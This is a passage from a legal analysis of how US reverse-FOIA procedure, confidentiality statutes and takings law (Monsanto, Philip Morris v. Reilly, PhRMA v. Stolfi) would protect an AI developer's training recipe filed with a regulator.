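If someone requests the recipe, the agency should warn the developer. In 1987, President Ronald Reagan ordered agencies to set up procedures for notifying submitters when someone requests their confidential commercial information (Reagan Library 1987, section 1). The Department of Justice's *Reverse FOIA* explains that agencies must give notice if the submitter marked the material as confidential, or if the agency decides that it may have to disclose the material. The six exceptions include cases where the agency has already decided to withhold the records or a law requires their release.

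*Executive Order 12600* (Reagan, 1987) creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer that never received notice would have to base its complaint on something else, such as the agency's own regulations.

Once notified, the submitter gets a reasonable time to object. This is the most important stage, because judges in a reverse-FOIA suit normally consider only the evidence the agency had when it decided. Several courts have refused to consider sworn statements that companies produced only after suing. The developer should therefore explain in its first reply how a competitor would use each part of the recipe, and support this with statements from its engineers. The explanation and the statements are also sensitive, and they become part of the agency's file.

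If the agency rejects the developer's objection, it must explain why in writing and set a release date that leaves the developer a reasonable number of days to go to court. The developer has to sue between the decision and the release, because judges won't review a decision the agency hasn't made, and a reverse-FOIA suit has no purpose once the record is out. If the requester withdraws the request, the court dismisses the case, and the developer may have to start again if someone else requests the same document.

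A developer suing to block release is in a weaker position than an agency defending the same secret in court. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the judge defers to the agency instead of deciding the question afresh. The Department of Justice cites decisions in which it was enough for the agency's prediction about the effects of release to be as plausible as the company's. So if the evidence is evenly balanced, the agency can release the recipe.

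Submitters sometimes win outright. One court permanently barred NASA from releasing information from the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, because the agency had dismissed the company's evidence without offering any of its own. In a later ruling, a judge refused to let NASA fix a poor decision by reconsidering it. More often, a court that finds an agency's reasoning inadequate sends the matter back to the agency.

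### The helicopter and engine makers

This happened to two subsidiaries of United Technologies, the helicopter maker Sikorsky and the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. The Defense Contract Management Agency kept staff at their factories and wrote to them when it found problems. In March 2004 a television reporter in New Haven, Connecticut, asked the agency for the notices it had sent Sikorsky about the Black Hawk helicopter. A newspaper reporter later asked for an audit of a Pratt & Whitney engine centre and related documents.

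The agency's regional director at first refused the Sikorsky request, saying release would reduce the quality of the information contractors gave the agency. The reporter appealed within the agency, and a more senior official reversed the decision. Sikorsky learned that the agency planned to release the notices only after this reversal. It objected in February 2005 and lost in December. Pratt & Whitney supplied sworn statements and a version of the documents with its secrets blacked out, but the agency accepted only some of the deletions.

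Both companies sued in late 2005 and lost in the trial court in 2008. *United Technologies Corp. v. United States Department of Defense* (Henderson, 2010) reversed that ruling. The court rejected the companies' argument that competitors would show the documents to foreign customers as proof of poor quality, because Exemption 4 does not protect against embarrassment or damage to reputation. It accepted their argument that competitors could learn from the documents how to improve their own factories. Even after the agency's deletions, the pages identified particular parts and described when and how the companies carried out inspections. The agency had only asserted that release would do no substantial competitive harm, and Henderson held that this "naked conclusion" was "not enough".

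Six years after the first request, the court told the agency to reconsider and to give proper reasons if it could, but did not grant the companies a permanent ban.

The court applied the old test of competitive harm, so today the companies would find it easier to show that their information was confidential. The ruling is still a useful guide to item (f), the safety results, because a test report can be both embarrassing and technically useful. A developer that complains mainly about bad publicity is likely to lose, and would do better to point to the lines that describe how it builds its tests or reveal part of its training method.

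### After a mistaken release

None of these steps helps if an official sends out the wrong file. In 2025 the appeals court in Washington held in *Human Rights Defense Center v. United States Park Police* that FOIA doesn't give judges the power to order a requester to return such material, and neither does their inherent authority to manage their own proceedings. The Center, a nonprofit that publishes news about prisons, had asked the Park Police for records of legal claims the force had paid. The force accidentally left some names unredacted. A trial judge granted the force's request to claw them back, but the appeals court reversed that decision.

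A trial judge in Washington nevertheless allowed a clawback in July 2025, after the federal firearms agency mistakenly disclosed information to Gun Owners of America, a lobbying group. Heise and Huff (2026) report in *FOIA Court Case Update* that the judge distinguished the Park Police decision "with some difficulty". Everything the agency had meant to redact was properly exempt, and other statutes prohibited disclosing most of it. An appeal was pending in late January 2026.

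If that reasoning stands, an AI developer could argue that the Trade Secrets Act is also an independent prohibition. The requester would reply that the Act restricts officials, not the person who receives a document. The developer might instead sue the recipient, as in the Oregon case about the chemical formula, *Myers v. Williams*. The order in that case did not rest on FOIA, so the Park Police decision does not rule out a similar order.

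### Congress, other agencies, contractors and courts

FOIA's exemptions limit the public's right to records but have little effect on sharing within government. The Act expressly gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. Agencies generally apply this rule only to committees and treat an individual member like any other requester. In 1976 the appeals court in Washington refused to stop the Federal Trade Commission from giving a House subcommittee Ashland Oil's estimates of its natural gas reserves. The judges presumed that the committee would handle the figures responsibly. If a member read out part of a recipe at a hearing, the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause would protect that member from being sued or prosecuted for it.

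Sharing with other agencies also depends on whether a law authorises it. Many statutes do, including the one under which the regulator collected the information. The Paperwork Reduction Act offers some protection by making the receiving agency's staff subject to the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as the first agency's staff. But each transfer still lets more people read the information and puts it on more computer systems, and the developer may not hear about it.

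Contractors are a more serious gap. An AI regulator might well hire outside specialists to examine a recipe or re-run part of the training, and some of them might later work for a competitor. The Trade Secrets Act does not name ordinary contractors, so unless the regulator's own statute covers them, the developer would depend on the terms of their contract with the government. The developer could still sue the contractor under ordinary trade secret law.

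A judge may also order the regulator to hand over a recipe filing that is relevant to somebody else's lawsuit, because an exemption from FOIA is not a privilege against producing evidence. Copyright owners, for example, might want item (b), the data mixture with its sources, although they would normally demand it from the developer first. Judges can restrict such material to the parties' lawyers and experts, and the federal rules of procedure mention trade secrets as a reason to do so.

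### Stronger promises in particular statutes

Some regulators work under statutes that forbid disclosure more directly. Section 10 of the federal pesticide law bars EPA from making public trade secrets or confidential commercial information. If EPA disagrees with a company's claim, it must normally give 30 days' notice, during which the company can ask a court to rule. For pesticide filings, the section replaces the Trade Secrets Act with its own criminal penalties, which apply to contractors as well as federal employees.

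The promise of confidentiality has important exceptions. The results of safety tests on registered pesticides are open to the public. Manufacturing processes and the identity of inert ingredients are normally confidential, but EPA can release even those if it finds this necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment. If the risk is imminent, it can cut the notice period to ten days. EPA may also reveal formulas to federal agencies it consults, and at a public hearing when necessary to carry out the law. Under a similar rule for AI, much of item (f) would be public, and items (c) and (d) would normally be protected. The developer would lose that protection if the regulator decided that the training method itself was the danger.

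Section 14 of the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main law on industrial chemicals, forbids EPA to disclose information that falls within Exemption 4, provided that the company claimed confidentiality properly. Under a 2016 amendment, many claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again, but claims for descriptions of manufacturing processes do not. The section still permits many disclosures, including to federal officials with health, environmental or law enforcement duties, contractors, state governments, and doctors treating a patient in an emergency. EPA must also disclose information when necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk. It may disclose information relevant to a proceeding under the Act, but must preserve confidentiality as far as practicable.

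Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act is the shortest of these provisions and the most closely connected to AI. In 2023 the Biden administration relied on the Act when it ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Officials may not disclose information collected under section 705(d) if the company asked for confidential treatment. The company doesn't have to prove that the information is a trade secret. The criminal penalty applies to "any person" who wilfully breaks the rule, which would include a contractor.

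The section's one exception is broad. It lets the government disclose the information if the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". The section does not require notice to the company or a finding of any particular danger. Congress has to renew most of the Act periodically, including this section, so a developer would need to check that the section was in force.

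It is uncertain how much protection these three provisions would add if a journalist sued for the records. Exemption 3 of FOIA covers information that another statute specifically protects, and an agency that relies on it need not satisfy the foreseeable-harm rule. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists none of the three, although it does list another part of the Defense Production Act, on filings about foreign investment. The list omits both statutes that courts have rejected and statutes that no court has considered, so it does not show which group the three provisions belong to. Without Exemption 3, the regulator would have to rely on Exemption 4.

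### Why it is hard to sue for damages

A reverse-FOIA suit can only prevent a release. If the recipe is already out, or if an agency has used it for its own purposes, the developer will want compensation, which is difficult to get. Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the United States without its consent. The Administrative Procedure Act gives this consent only for suits that do not seek damages.

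The Defend Trade Secrets Act, which lets companies sue each other in federal court, gives developers little protection against disclosure by officials. It creates no claim against "any otherwise lawful activity" of a federal, state or local government body. A developer could argue that a disclosure was unlawful because it breached the Trade Secrets Act. The developer would still have to overcome sovereign immunity, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act contains no express consent to suits against the United States.

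The Federal Tort Claims Act is more promising. It allows claims for wrongs that federal employees commit at work if a private person would be liable under state law. It excludes decisions that involve official discretion, and an agency might argue that releasing a document is such a decision. The appeals court in Washington rejected that defence in 2005, after Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals accused the FDA of posting its trade secrets on the agency's website. The court let the claim proceed because officials have no discretion to disclose trade secrets unlawfully. The developer would still have to prove that its recipe was a trade secret under state law and how much it lost.

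The developer usually could not sue the responsible official instead, because Congress has protected federal employees from personal liability for ordinary wrongs committed in the course of their work. If a statute or valid regulation authorised the disclosure or use, it would be lawful and these claims would all fail. The developer would then have to argue that the government had taken its property and owed compensation under the Constitution.

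## Must the US government pay if it discloses or uses a filed secret?

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the clause to secrets that a company had filed with a regulator. The decision's central rule is that the right to payment depends on what protection the law guaranteed for the secrets when the company filed them. Later courts have extended the decision in some respects and limited it in others.

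### What Monsanto filed

Monsanto was one of a fairly small number of companies that invented new active ingredients for pesticides. The trial court found that a promising candidate typically cost $5 million to $15 million a year for several years, and that a company might wait 14 to 22 years for any return. The average company tested 20,000 chemicals for each one it brought to market, while Monsanto tested 10,000.

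To register its products, Monsanto gave the government health, safety and environmental data that had cost it over $23.6 million. It also used the data to develop other products, and kept it under strict security because competitors could have used it the same way. The nearest equivalent in the example filing is item (f), the safety test results. Pesticide formulas are more like a training recipe, and in 1947 Congress had forbidden officials to disclose them. The 1947 law did not cover disclosure of test data, but the Department of Agriculture, which then ran the programme, did not publish it.

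### How Congress changed the rules

Congress made a much stronger promise in the *Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act of 1972*. Applicants could now mark anything they considered a trade secret or confidential commercial information. EPA, which had taken over the programme in 1970, could not publish material that its head judged to contain or relate to such information.

The Act also let EPA rely on one company's tests when assessing a competitor's similar product, as long as the competitor offered reasonable compensation. But EPA could not reuse protected material without the owner's permission.

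EPA and the companies soon disagreed about what counted as a trade secret under the Act. EPA thought the term mainly covered formulas and manufacturing processes, while the companies argued that it also covered their test data. Several courts agreed with the companies, and their rulings prevented EPA from publishing or reusing much of the data in its files. New registrations almost stopped, as the Supreme Court later recounted in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985).

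In 1978 Congress opened most of the test data to the public and widened EPA's power to reuse it. Monsanto sued, arguing that publication and reuse would each take its property.

The trial court agreed. It found that reuse gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense" and that publication effectively destroyed the property. It thought the public could learn all it needed from the label and from EPA's decision to approve the product. The court permanently barred EPA from applying the new provisions, and the government appealed to the Supreme Court.

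### Why a trade secret counts as property

Justice Harry Blackmun, who wrote the Supreme Court's opinion, first had to decide whether Monsanto's data was property at all. Because the Constitution protects property but does not create it, he looked to the law of Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters. Missouri treated trade secrets as property. Blackmun added that a trade secret is like other property in many ways. Its owner can sell it or place it in a trust, and it passes to the trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. The Court had already applied the Takings Clause to other intangible interests, such as contracts and liens.

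EPA replied that the federal pesticide law had overridden any property rights in the data under state law. Blackmun rejected this argument because it would let Congress escape the Takings Clause whenever it liked.

The choice of state law helps submitters because Missouri used the broad definition of a trade secret from the Restatement of Torts, which an appeals court had rejected for FOIA a year earlier. Test data about a finished product could therefore be a trade secret in a claim for compensation even if it was not one under FOIA. An AI developer could make the same argument for its safety results, and perhaps for its total compute, if they were secret and valuable to competitors.

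### When regulation becomes a taking

Governments constantly reduce the value of property by regulating it, and they usually owe the owners nothing. The Supreme Court has never found a formula for deciding when regulation goes so far that it amounts to a taking. Instead, it uses a balancing test named after *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). Judges weigh the character of the government's action, its economic impact on the owner, and how far it interferes with the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, meaning what the owner could fairly count on when it invested.

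Blackmun found that Monsanto's expectations were enough to decide the case for much of the data. An expectation has to be more than one side's hope, so he asked what the government had given Monsanto reason to believe when the company made each filing. The answer depended on the filing date because Congress had changed the rules twice.

**Before 22 October 1972**, the pesticide law did not say what EPA could do with test data, so Monsanto relied on the Trade Secrets Act. Blackmun wrote that the Act "is not a guarantee of confidentiality to submitters of data". It punishes only disclosures that no law authorises, and Congress could always authorise disclosure later. Pesticides had long drawn public concern and regulation, so Monsanto should have known that the government might one day publish the data. Without an express promise of secrecy, publication would not be a taking.

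Monsanto's complaint about reuse was even weaker. The Trade Secrets Act forbids officials to disclose secrets, but EPA discloses nothing when it consults its own files. Evidence also suggested that companies knew about the practice. In 1972 the pesticide makers' trade association told a Senate subcommittee that officials already relied on one company's data to register another's product.

**From 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978.** During these years Congress explicitly promised both confidentiality and exclusive use for trade secrets that companies had marked. That promise gave Monsanto a reasonable expectation, and EPA would defeat it by publishing or reusing the data under its new powers. The government would then have to pay, provided that:

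- the data was a trade secret under Missouri law;
- Monsanto had marked it as one when filing;
- the publication or reuse contradicted the promise; and
- arbitration had not already made good the loss.

Congress had tried in 1975 to extend the same protection back to data filed since January 1970. The Court gave the extension no weight, because a promise made in 1975 could not have affected what Monsanto expected when it filed in 1970.

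**After 30 September 1978**, Monsanto knew in advance that EPA could publish its safety data and could eventually reuse it. If it filed anyway, it had little ground to object when EPA did what the law allowed. Monsanto argued that the government was making it give up property in exchange for permission to sell pesticides. Blackmun answered that the government may regulate pesticide sales, and that a company that valued its secrets more than the American market could choose to sell only abroad. Monsanto had continued to file data and expanded its research. The condition only had to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest, which is an easy test to meet.

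Congress can therefore create a right to compensation by promising secrecy in a statute, or avoid creating one by announcing in advance that the government will disclose filings. It can also withdraw the promise for future filings, and has to pay only if it breaks the promise for secrets companies have already filed.

### O'Connor's objection

The vote was 7–1, with one justice not taking part. O'Connor (1984), in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company*, agreed with most of the opinion but thought that publishing the oldest data would be a taking. Before 1972, no law had permitted officials to publish such data, they had not usually done so, and applicants had not expected it.

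O'Connor was "frankly puzzled" by the majority's reliance on the history of pesticide regulation. Regulation was at least as heavy after 1972, yet the majority found a reasonable expectation of secrecy for that period. She also could not see why the 1972 promise should count for more than the Trade Secrets Act. Both laws forbade disclosure, but the Trade Secrets Act carried substantial criminal penalties, while the 1972 Act punished officials only if they intended to defraud. The majority seemed to require Congress to put its promise near the pesticide rules in the statute book. She found this strange because a company like Monsanto employs lawyers who read the whole code.

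She treated reuse within EPA separately, because it harms a company less than publication does. It may help a competitor in the United States, but it does not affect the company's position in foreign markets. The trial court had found that, before October 1972, officials used Monsanto's data to grant only two competitors' registrations, and that Monsanto did not know about either beforehand. She would have sent this issue back for more evidence about what Monsanto expected.

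The majority had a partial answer, since the Trade Secrets Act gave no assurance that Congress would not authorise disclosure later. But Congress could also amend the 1972 Act, and did so in 1978, so the majority's distinction looks weak. It is still the law, and it matters to an AI developer because the Trade Secrets Act would be the main safeguard if Congress created an AI regulator without enacting a confidentiality clause.

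### Ten years of exclusive use, then paid use

The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* still contains the 1978 compromise on reuse, with some additions. For a new active ingredient, the ten years of data exclusivity start when EPA first registers the pesticide. The company can get up to three more years by registering the product for minor uses that meet certain conditions, such as farmers having too few effective alternatives.

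After that, EPA may reuse the data if the competitor offers to pay. Reuse becomes free 15 years after the company filed the data. Suppose a company filed its tests in 2020 and EPA registered the product in 2022. Without any extension, the company would have exclusive use until 2032 and a right to payment until 2035.

If the two companies cannot agree on a price within 90 days, either can demand binding arbitration. EPA does not delay the competitor's registration while they argue. A data owner that refuses to take part loses its right to payment, and a competitor that refuses to take part or to pay loses its registration. Judges can set aside the arbitrators' findings only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct.

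The U.S. Code's *Protection of trade secrets and other information* still applies the exclusivity rules to the use of published test data for registration, so a competitor can read the data but cannot rely on it to get a product approved. Because these rules do not bind foreign regulators, EPA also may not knowingly give a company's data to pesticide businesses that operate abroad. Anyone who wants to inspect the data must affirm that they will not pass it to such a business, and EPA keeps a record of their names.

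Congress did not tell the arbitrators how to set a price. *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, a 1986 article in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law, describes the resulting dispute. The large companies that produced the data wanted to be paid what it was worth to a competitor, including the benefit of reaching the market sooner. The smaller companies that used the data wanted to pay only a share of what the tests had cost.

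In the leading arbitration, the chemical company PPG had relied on data from its competitor Stauffer and entered the market five years earlier than it otherwise could have. The arbitrators based the award on the value of this head start, which they put at about $14 million, rather than on an equal share of the testing costs, which would have been about $1.5 million. The article criticises this approach as contrary to Congress's aim of encouraging competition. Stauffer still claimed that the award was about $50 million too low.

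Stauffer and 12 other firms then challenged the arbitration itself in the Union Carbide case. Article III of the Constitution gives the judicial power to judges with life tenure and protected salaries, and the firms argued that Congress could not assign their claims to private arbitrators with so little judicial review. All nine justices rejected the challenge, though not all for the same reasons.

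O'Connor wrote the Supreme Court's opinion this time. The right to payment from a competitor came from the federal pesticide law, not from state property law, so Congress had more freedom in choosing how to settle disputes over it. The payments were also part of a programme to protect public health. Congress could have charged competitors a fee and used public money to subsidise the companies that produced data. Instead it combined the two steps and let the companies negotiate. EPA could enforce the scheme by cancelling registrations, with little need for the courts, but judges could still correct misconduct and constitutional errors.

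The opinion also went a little further than the Monsanto decision, in which Blackmun had said only that companies that filed after 1978, knowing the terms, could not reasonably expect more protection than the statute gave them. O'Connor reasoned that these companies had no property right under state law in the data that EPA could reuse, because disclosing a secret to someone with no duty to keep it ends that right.

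The Court did not decide whether a data owner could ask a judge to enforce an award. A federal trial court in Washington later ruled that an owner could, in *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C.* (2002).

Congress has given AI developers no comparable period of exclusivity.

### Payment comes after the disclosure

The trial court stopped EPA at Monsanto's request, but the Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. A court may not block the government from taking property if a law authorises the taking for a public use and the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The Constitution does not require the government to pay first.

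The trial court had regarded reuse as a private benefit to Monsanto's competitors. Blackmun accepted that they would benefit most directly but said that a taking needs only a conceivable public character. Reuse met that test because Congress wanted to avoid duplicate research and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. Publication also had a public purpose because it let people check EPA's decisions and judge the risks of using a product.

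The owner can seek payment under the Tucker Act, which allows claims against the United States "founded either upon the Constitution" or on certain other grounds, including contracts. The Act gives the government's consent to be sued, which a developer would lack for many other damages claims. Congress had not mentioned the Tucker Act in the pesticide law, and the Court refused to treat that omission as withdrawing the right to sue. Monsanto first had to seek payment from competitors through arbitration where that was available. It could then sue the government for any shortfall in what was then called the Claims Court.

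A reverse-FOIA suit can stop only an unlawful release. If a valid law authorises the release, the developer can only ask for money, and only if the release breaks an earlier promise. Congress can provide a stronger remedy in a particular statute, as it did for manufacturing processes in the pesticide law.

Compensation also covers only the loss of the owner's advantage over competitors. Blackmun explained in a footnote that the government does not have to pay if sales of a pesticide fall because published data reveals harmful side effects and customers think less of the product.

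The Court never decided what Monsanto's data was worth, because the trial court had made no findings about its value. The Stauffer arbitration suggests how widely estimates can differ. In a dispute over a training recipe, the two sides could disagree about how much the experiments behind it cost, how much time a competitor would save by reading it, and how soon the competitor would have found the same methods independently.

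### The example filing under three possible laws

Suppose that in 2027 Congress forbids an AI regulator to publish anything a developer marks as a trade secret, or to use it for another company's benefit. A developer files its training recipe in 2028. In 2030 Congress decides that the public should know how companies train autonomous agents, and orders the regulator to publish the files.

The developer would be in the same position as Monsanto with its data from 1972 to 1978. It probably couldn't stop the publication, but it would have a strong claim to payment for the reinforcement learning tasks, the rewards, the training schedule, the data proportions and a detailed architecture. For the safety results, it could claim the value of any testing methods that competitors copied, but not sales lost because customers learned that the model had failed a test. By the same reasoning, it could not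 recover the cost of lawsuits by copyright owners who found their work in the list of data sources.

A recipe that the developer filed in 2031 would have no such protection, because the developer would know when filing it that the regulator would publish it. This could be a serious weakness in a fast-moving industry, where the newest recipe is usually the most valuable.

The developer's claim also depends on the exact wording of the promise. If the 2027 law prohibited publication but did not mention use, the developer would have little basis for a claim if an official used its reward functions to advise a competitor. A promise that covered only material the regulator agreed was a trade secret would also be less reliable. The 1972 Act had this defect, which led to years of litigation.

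**If Congress required the filing but did not mention confidentiality**, the developer would have to rely on the Trade Secrets Act, as Monsanto did for its oldest data. The developer could probably stop an official from releasing the tasks and rewards without legal authority. But if Congress later authorised publication, the developer would probably get no compensation.

An AI developer could try to distinguish its case from Monsanto's by pointing to AI's much shorter history of regulation. The federal government had regulated pesticides since 1910, and the Court relied on that long history when it said that Monsanto should have foreseen disclosure. But the developer would still lack an express promise, and public concern about AI is already considerable. A confidentiality regulation or a written assurance from the agency might fill the gap, but Monsanto leaves this unsettled because the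 only promise the Court found sufficient there was in a statute.

**A law that reserves a right to publish.** Suppose the statute protects training methods unless the regulator finds that the public needs to know about a danger. If the regulator made that finding and published the reward functions, it would owe nothing, even if publication destroyed their value. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act contains a reservation of this kind, an exception for national defence.

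The government can rely on a reservation only for the disclosures and uses it covers. After 1978, Monsanto could still expect EPA to respect the limits in the statute, including the ten years of exclusive use. So if an AI law allowed the regulator to publish only safety results, a developer could ask a court to stop the regulator from publishing its training schedule. If Congress later allowed the regulator to disclose more, the developer could seek compensation for the recipes it had filed under the narrower law.

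A developer that disliked the terms could decline to sell its model in the United States. The Court considered that a real choice for Monsanto, which sold pesticides around the world. The choice would be much less realistic for a developer with mostly American customers, but nothing in the decision suggests that such a developer would therefore be entitled to compensation.

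## How have later courts applied Monsanto, including to AI training data?

Monsanto could not sell pesticides without giving EPA its data, but the Supreme Court still treated the filing as a voluntary exchange. If permission to sell any product counts as a benefit, a government can demand almost any secret in return and owe nothing for publishing it, as long as it announced its terms in advance. Courts have since disagreed about how far this reasoning extends, and the newest dispute concerns the data AI developers use to train their models.

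### Cigarettes and raisins

Tobacco companies won the clearest victory for submitters in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). A 1996 Massachusetts law required them to give state health officials a list of the ingredients added to each brand, in order of quantity. Officials could publish a list if they concluded that publication might reduce risks to public health. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, held that the law would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation.

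The judges who ruled for the companies gave different reasons. Judge Juan Torruella's lead opinion applied the Penn Central balancing test. Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets. Federal law already required ingredient lists, but it let companies leave out the brand names and told officials to keep the lists confidential. Torruella therefore thought the companies could reasonably expect secrecy, even though the tobacco industry was regulated. He also doubted that permission to keep selling a lawful product was the kind of benefit Monsanto had received. Judge Bruce Selya would have skipped the balancing test and treated publication of a trade secret as an automatic, or per se, taking.

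A developer would cite this case first, because an ingredient list in order of quantity is much like item (b) of the example filing, the data mixture with its sources.

The Supreme Court limited the voluntary exchange argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Under a programme meant to support raisin prices, the government could make growers hand over part of their crop without payment, and in one season it demanded 47%. The Horne family refused and was fined. The government argued that anyone who chose to sell raisins had accepted this condition, just as Monsanto had accepted EPA's. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that selling produce across state lines is not a special benefit for which the government may demand part of a crop without payment. He distinguished *Monsanto* as a case in which the government wanted information about the dangers of hazardous substances.

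So it may matter whether a judge thinks an AI model is more like a pesticide or a raisin. A developer that sells a code-completion tool would want the judge to compare it to a raisin. But the regulator in the example asks for the training recipe because it suspects that the tool is really an autonomous agent, and a judge who shares that suspicion will probably think the tool is more like a pesticide.

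### When only the regulator sees the secret

The tobacco companies feared that competitors would read the lists. A company has a much weaker claim if only the regulator sees the information, as an investment firm learned in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011). Managers who control at least $100 million in certain US securities must report their holdings every quarter to the federal markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC normally publishes these reports, but managers can ask for confidential treatment. Full Value regarded its holdings as trade secrets and wanted an exemption from reporting them at all.

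The appeals court in Washington held that showing the holdings to the SEC alone was not a taking. This makes sense because a trade secret's value depends on keeping it from competitors, and the SEC does not compete with the firms it supervises. The court did not rule on publication because the SEC had not yet decided to publish anything.

A developer ordered to file its recipe in confidence could therefore expect no compensation for the filing itself, even if it feared leaks. It might have a claim later if officials published the recipe or used it in breach of a promise. Many regulatory laws fall between the two extremes, promising confidentiality but reserving a power to publish. The leading recent case concerns such a law.

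### Oregon's drug-price law

Oregon passed the law in 2018 to give buyers of medicines more information about prices. A manufacturer must report to a state department if a drug costs $100 or more a month and its price rose by at least 10% in the previous year. The report covers the reasons for the increase, the costs of making and marketing the drug, the profit on it, and the ten highest prices that buyers in other countries paid. The department posts the reports on its website but leaves out trade secrets unless it decides that the public interest requires disclosing them.

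By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports. Their trade association, Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), put the total at more than 10,500 by the end of 2023. Although the state had not published any of this information, PhRMA sued, arguing that any use of the public-interest exception would be a taking unless the state paid compensation at the same time. A trial judge agreed in 2024, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025).

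Oregon first argued that there was nothing to decide, since it had never used the exception. Judge Lucy Koh, who wrote the opinion, disagreed because the state had not promised to leave the exception unused, and its lawyer had admitted it was "possible" that the lawsuit had influenced the decisions not to publish. This part of the ruling helps submitters because a lawsuit filed after officials have published a secret comes too late to protect it.

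PhRMA's main argument was that publication destroys a trade secret entirely and should count as an automatic taking. It relied on *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), in which the Supreme Court applied such a rule to a regulation that left land with no economic use. Koh disagreed, because the Supreme Court had used the balancing test in Monsanto, its only decision on an alleged taking of trade secrets, and because in Lucas it had distinguished land from personal property, whose owners ought to know that a new regulation might make it worthless.

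She added that publication would not always destroy a secret's whole value. Some secrets are compilations, and the state might publish one part while the rest stayed valuable. A training recipe is such a compilation. If a regulator released only the total compute, item (e), the developer's reinforcement learning tasks and reward functions would stay secret. If it released item (c), the recipe would lose much of its value. A developer claiming compensation would do better to value each item separately than to describe the recipe as one indivisible secret.

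### Why the drug makers should have expected disclosure

The Ninth Circuit then focused its balancing test mostly on what the manufacturers could reasonably expect. Governments have regulated medicines since at least 1906, and several states had recently passed price-transparency laws. Oregon's public records law has allowed the release of trade secrets in the public interest since 1973, and its general trade secret law has had a similar exception since 1987. The price law itself gave manufacturers notice that the state might publish their secrets. Koh therefore put the manufacturers in the same position as Monsanto after 1978, when the statute explicitly allowed disclosure.

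PhRMA cited the raisin case and replied that selling a lawful medicine is not a government favour. Koh conceded that this argument was "not entirely without support", but she thought PhRMA's case was closer to Monsanto. The raisin growers had lost physical goods, in a market that the government did not control as closely. A drug maker that valued its secrets more than its sales in Oregon could stop selling there.

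That choice is more realistic for one state than for the whole country, but the Supreme Court had offered Monsanto the same choice about the entire American market, so the Ninth Circuit was not being unusually harsh. The Ninth Circuit could also cite *Rowe*, a later First Circuit case about the companies that manage drug benefits for health plans. According to the controlling opinion, these companies should have expected possible disclosure because healthcare is heavily regulated. The tobacco decision therefore did not settle the matter for every industry, even in the First Circuit, which had protected the cigarette recipes.

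PhRMA had also made its task harder by bringing a facial challenge, which attacks a law as a whole. It had to show that every possible use of the exception would be a taking, so Koh could reject the challenge if she could think of one use that would not be. She left open the possibility that a company could win over a particular disclosure. She wrote that how much secrecy a company could expect would depend on the type of secret and on how the law had treated similar information before. Expectations might be especially low for health and safety information. By that reasoning, the developer's claim would be weakest for item (f), the safety test results, and stronger for reward functions, which have no comparable tradition of publication.

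All three judges rejected the takings claim. Judge Carlos Bea's partial dissent concerned the First Amendment, which protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. The majority treated the price reports as commercial speech, so Oregon had to show only that the law directly advanced a substantial interest and was no more extensive than necessary. Bea accepted that the state could demand facts such as prices and sales revenue, but he thought it needed a much stronger justification to make companies explain their pricing strategy.

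His brief comment on takings is narrower than Koh's opinion because he relied on Oregon's long-standing public-interest exception and did not mention heavy regulation. The exception is the safer ground because the result then depends on the notice the law gave companies when they filed. Heavy regulation is a vaguer standard, and a court could extend it to industries whose laws never mentioned disclosure.

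### PhRMA asks the Supreme Court

In February 2026, PhRMA asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The petition's second question is about takings. The case is now named for Sean O'Day, who replaced Andrew Stolfi as head of the Oregon department. Oregon at first chose not to respond, but the Court requested a response on 30 March, according to its docket for *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). On 22 June, the Court asked the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before it, for the government's views. Such a request shows some interest in a case and usually delays the decision on whether to hear it by several months.

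xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the Grok models, was one of PhRMA's supporters. Its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) warned that states could use the Oregon ruling to expose any company's methods, from xAI's training data to Coca-Cola's formula. It asked the justices to take up Selya's view that publishing a trade secret is an automatic taking. The Supreme Court has treated government intrusions on landowners' right to exclude others as automatic takings, and that right is even more central to a trade secret, where it is almost all the owner has.

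This is the best argument for changing the law, because publication deprives a company of its secret roughly as seizure deprives a grower of raisins. xAI went further and argued that the Supreme Court had, in substance, already applied an automatic rule in Monsanto, since a single factor, the company's expectations, decided the case. That is hard to accept, because Monsanto lost on the same factor for the data it filed before October 1972 and after September 1978. Under an automatic rule, publishing any of the data would have been a taking.

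If the justices adopted Selya's view, a government that wanted to publish a recipe would probably have to pay for it, even if the statute had given the developer advance notice. The date of filing would matter much less. The developer would still have to show that it had a trade secret, which xAI was finding difficult in its own case.

### What California asks AI developers to publish

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. The law has no confidential filing process, no official review of secrecy claims, and no exception for trade secrets.

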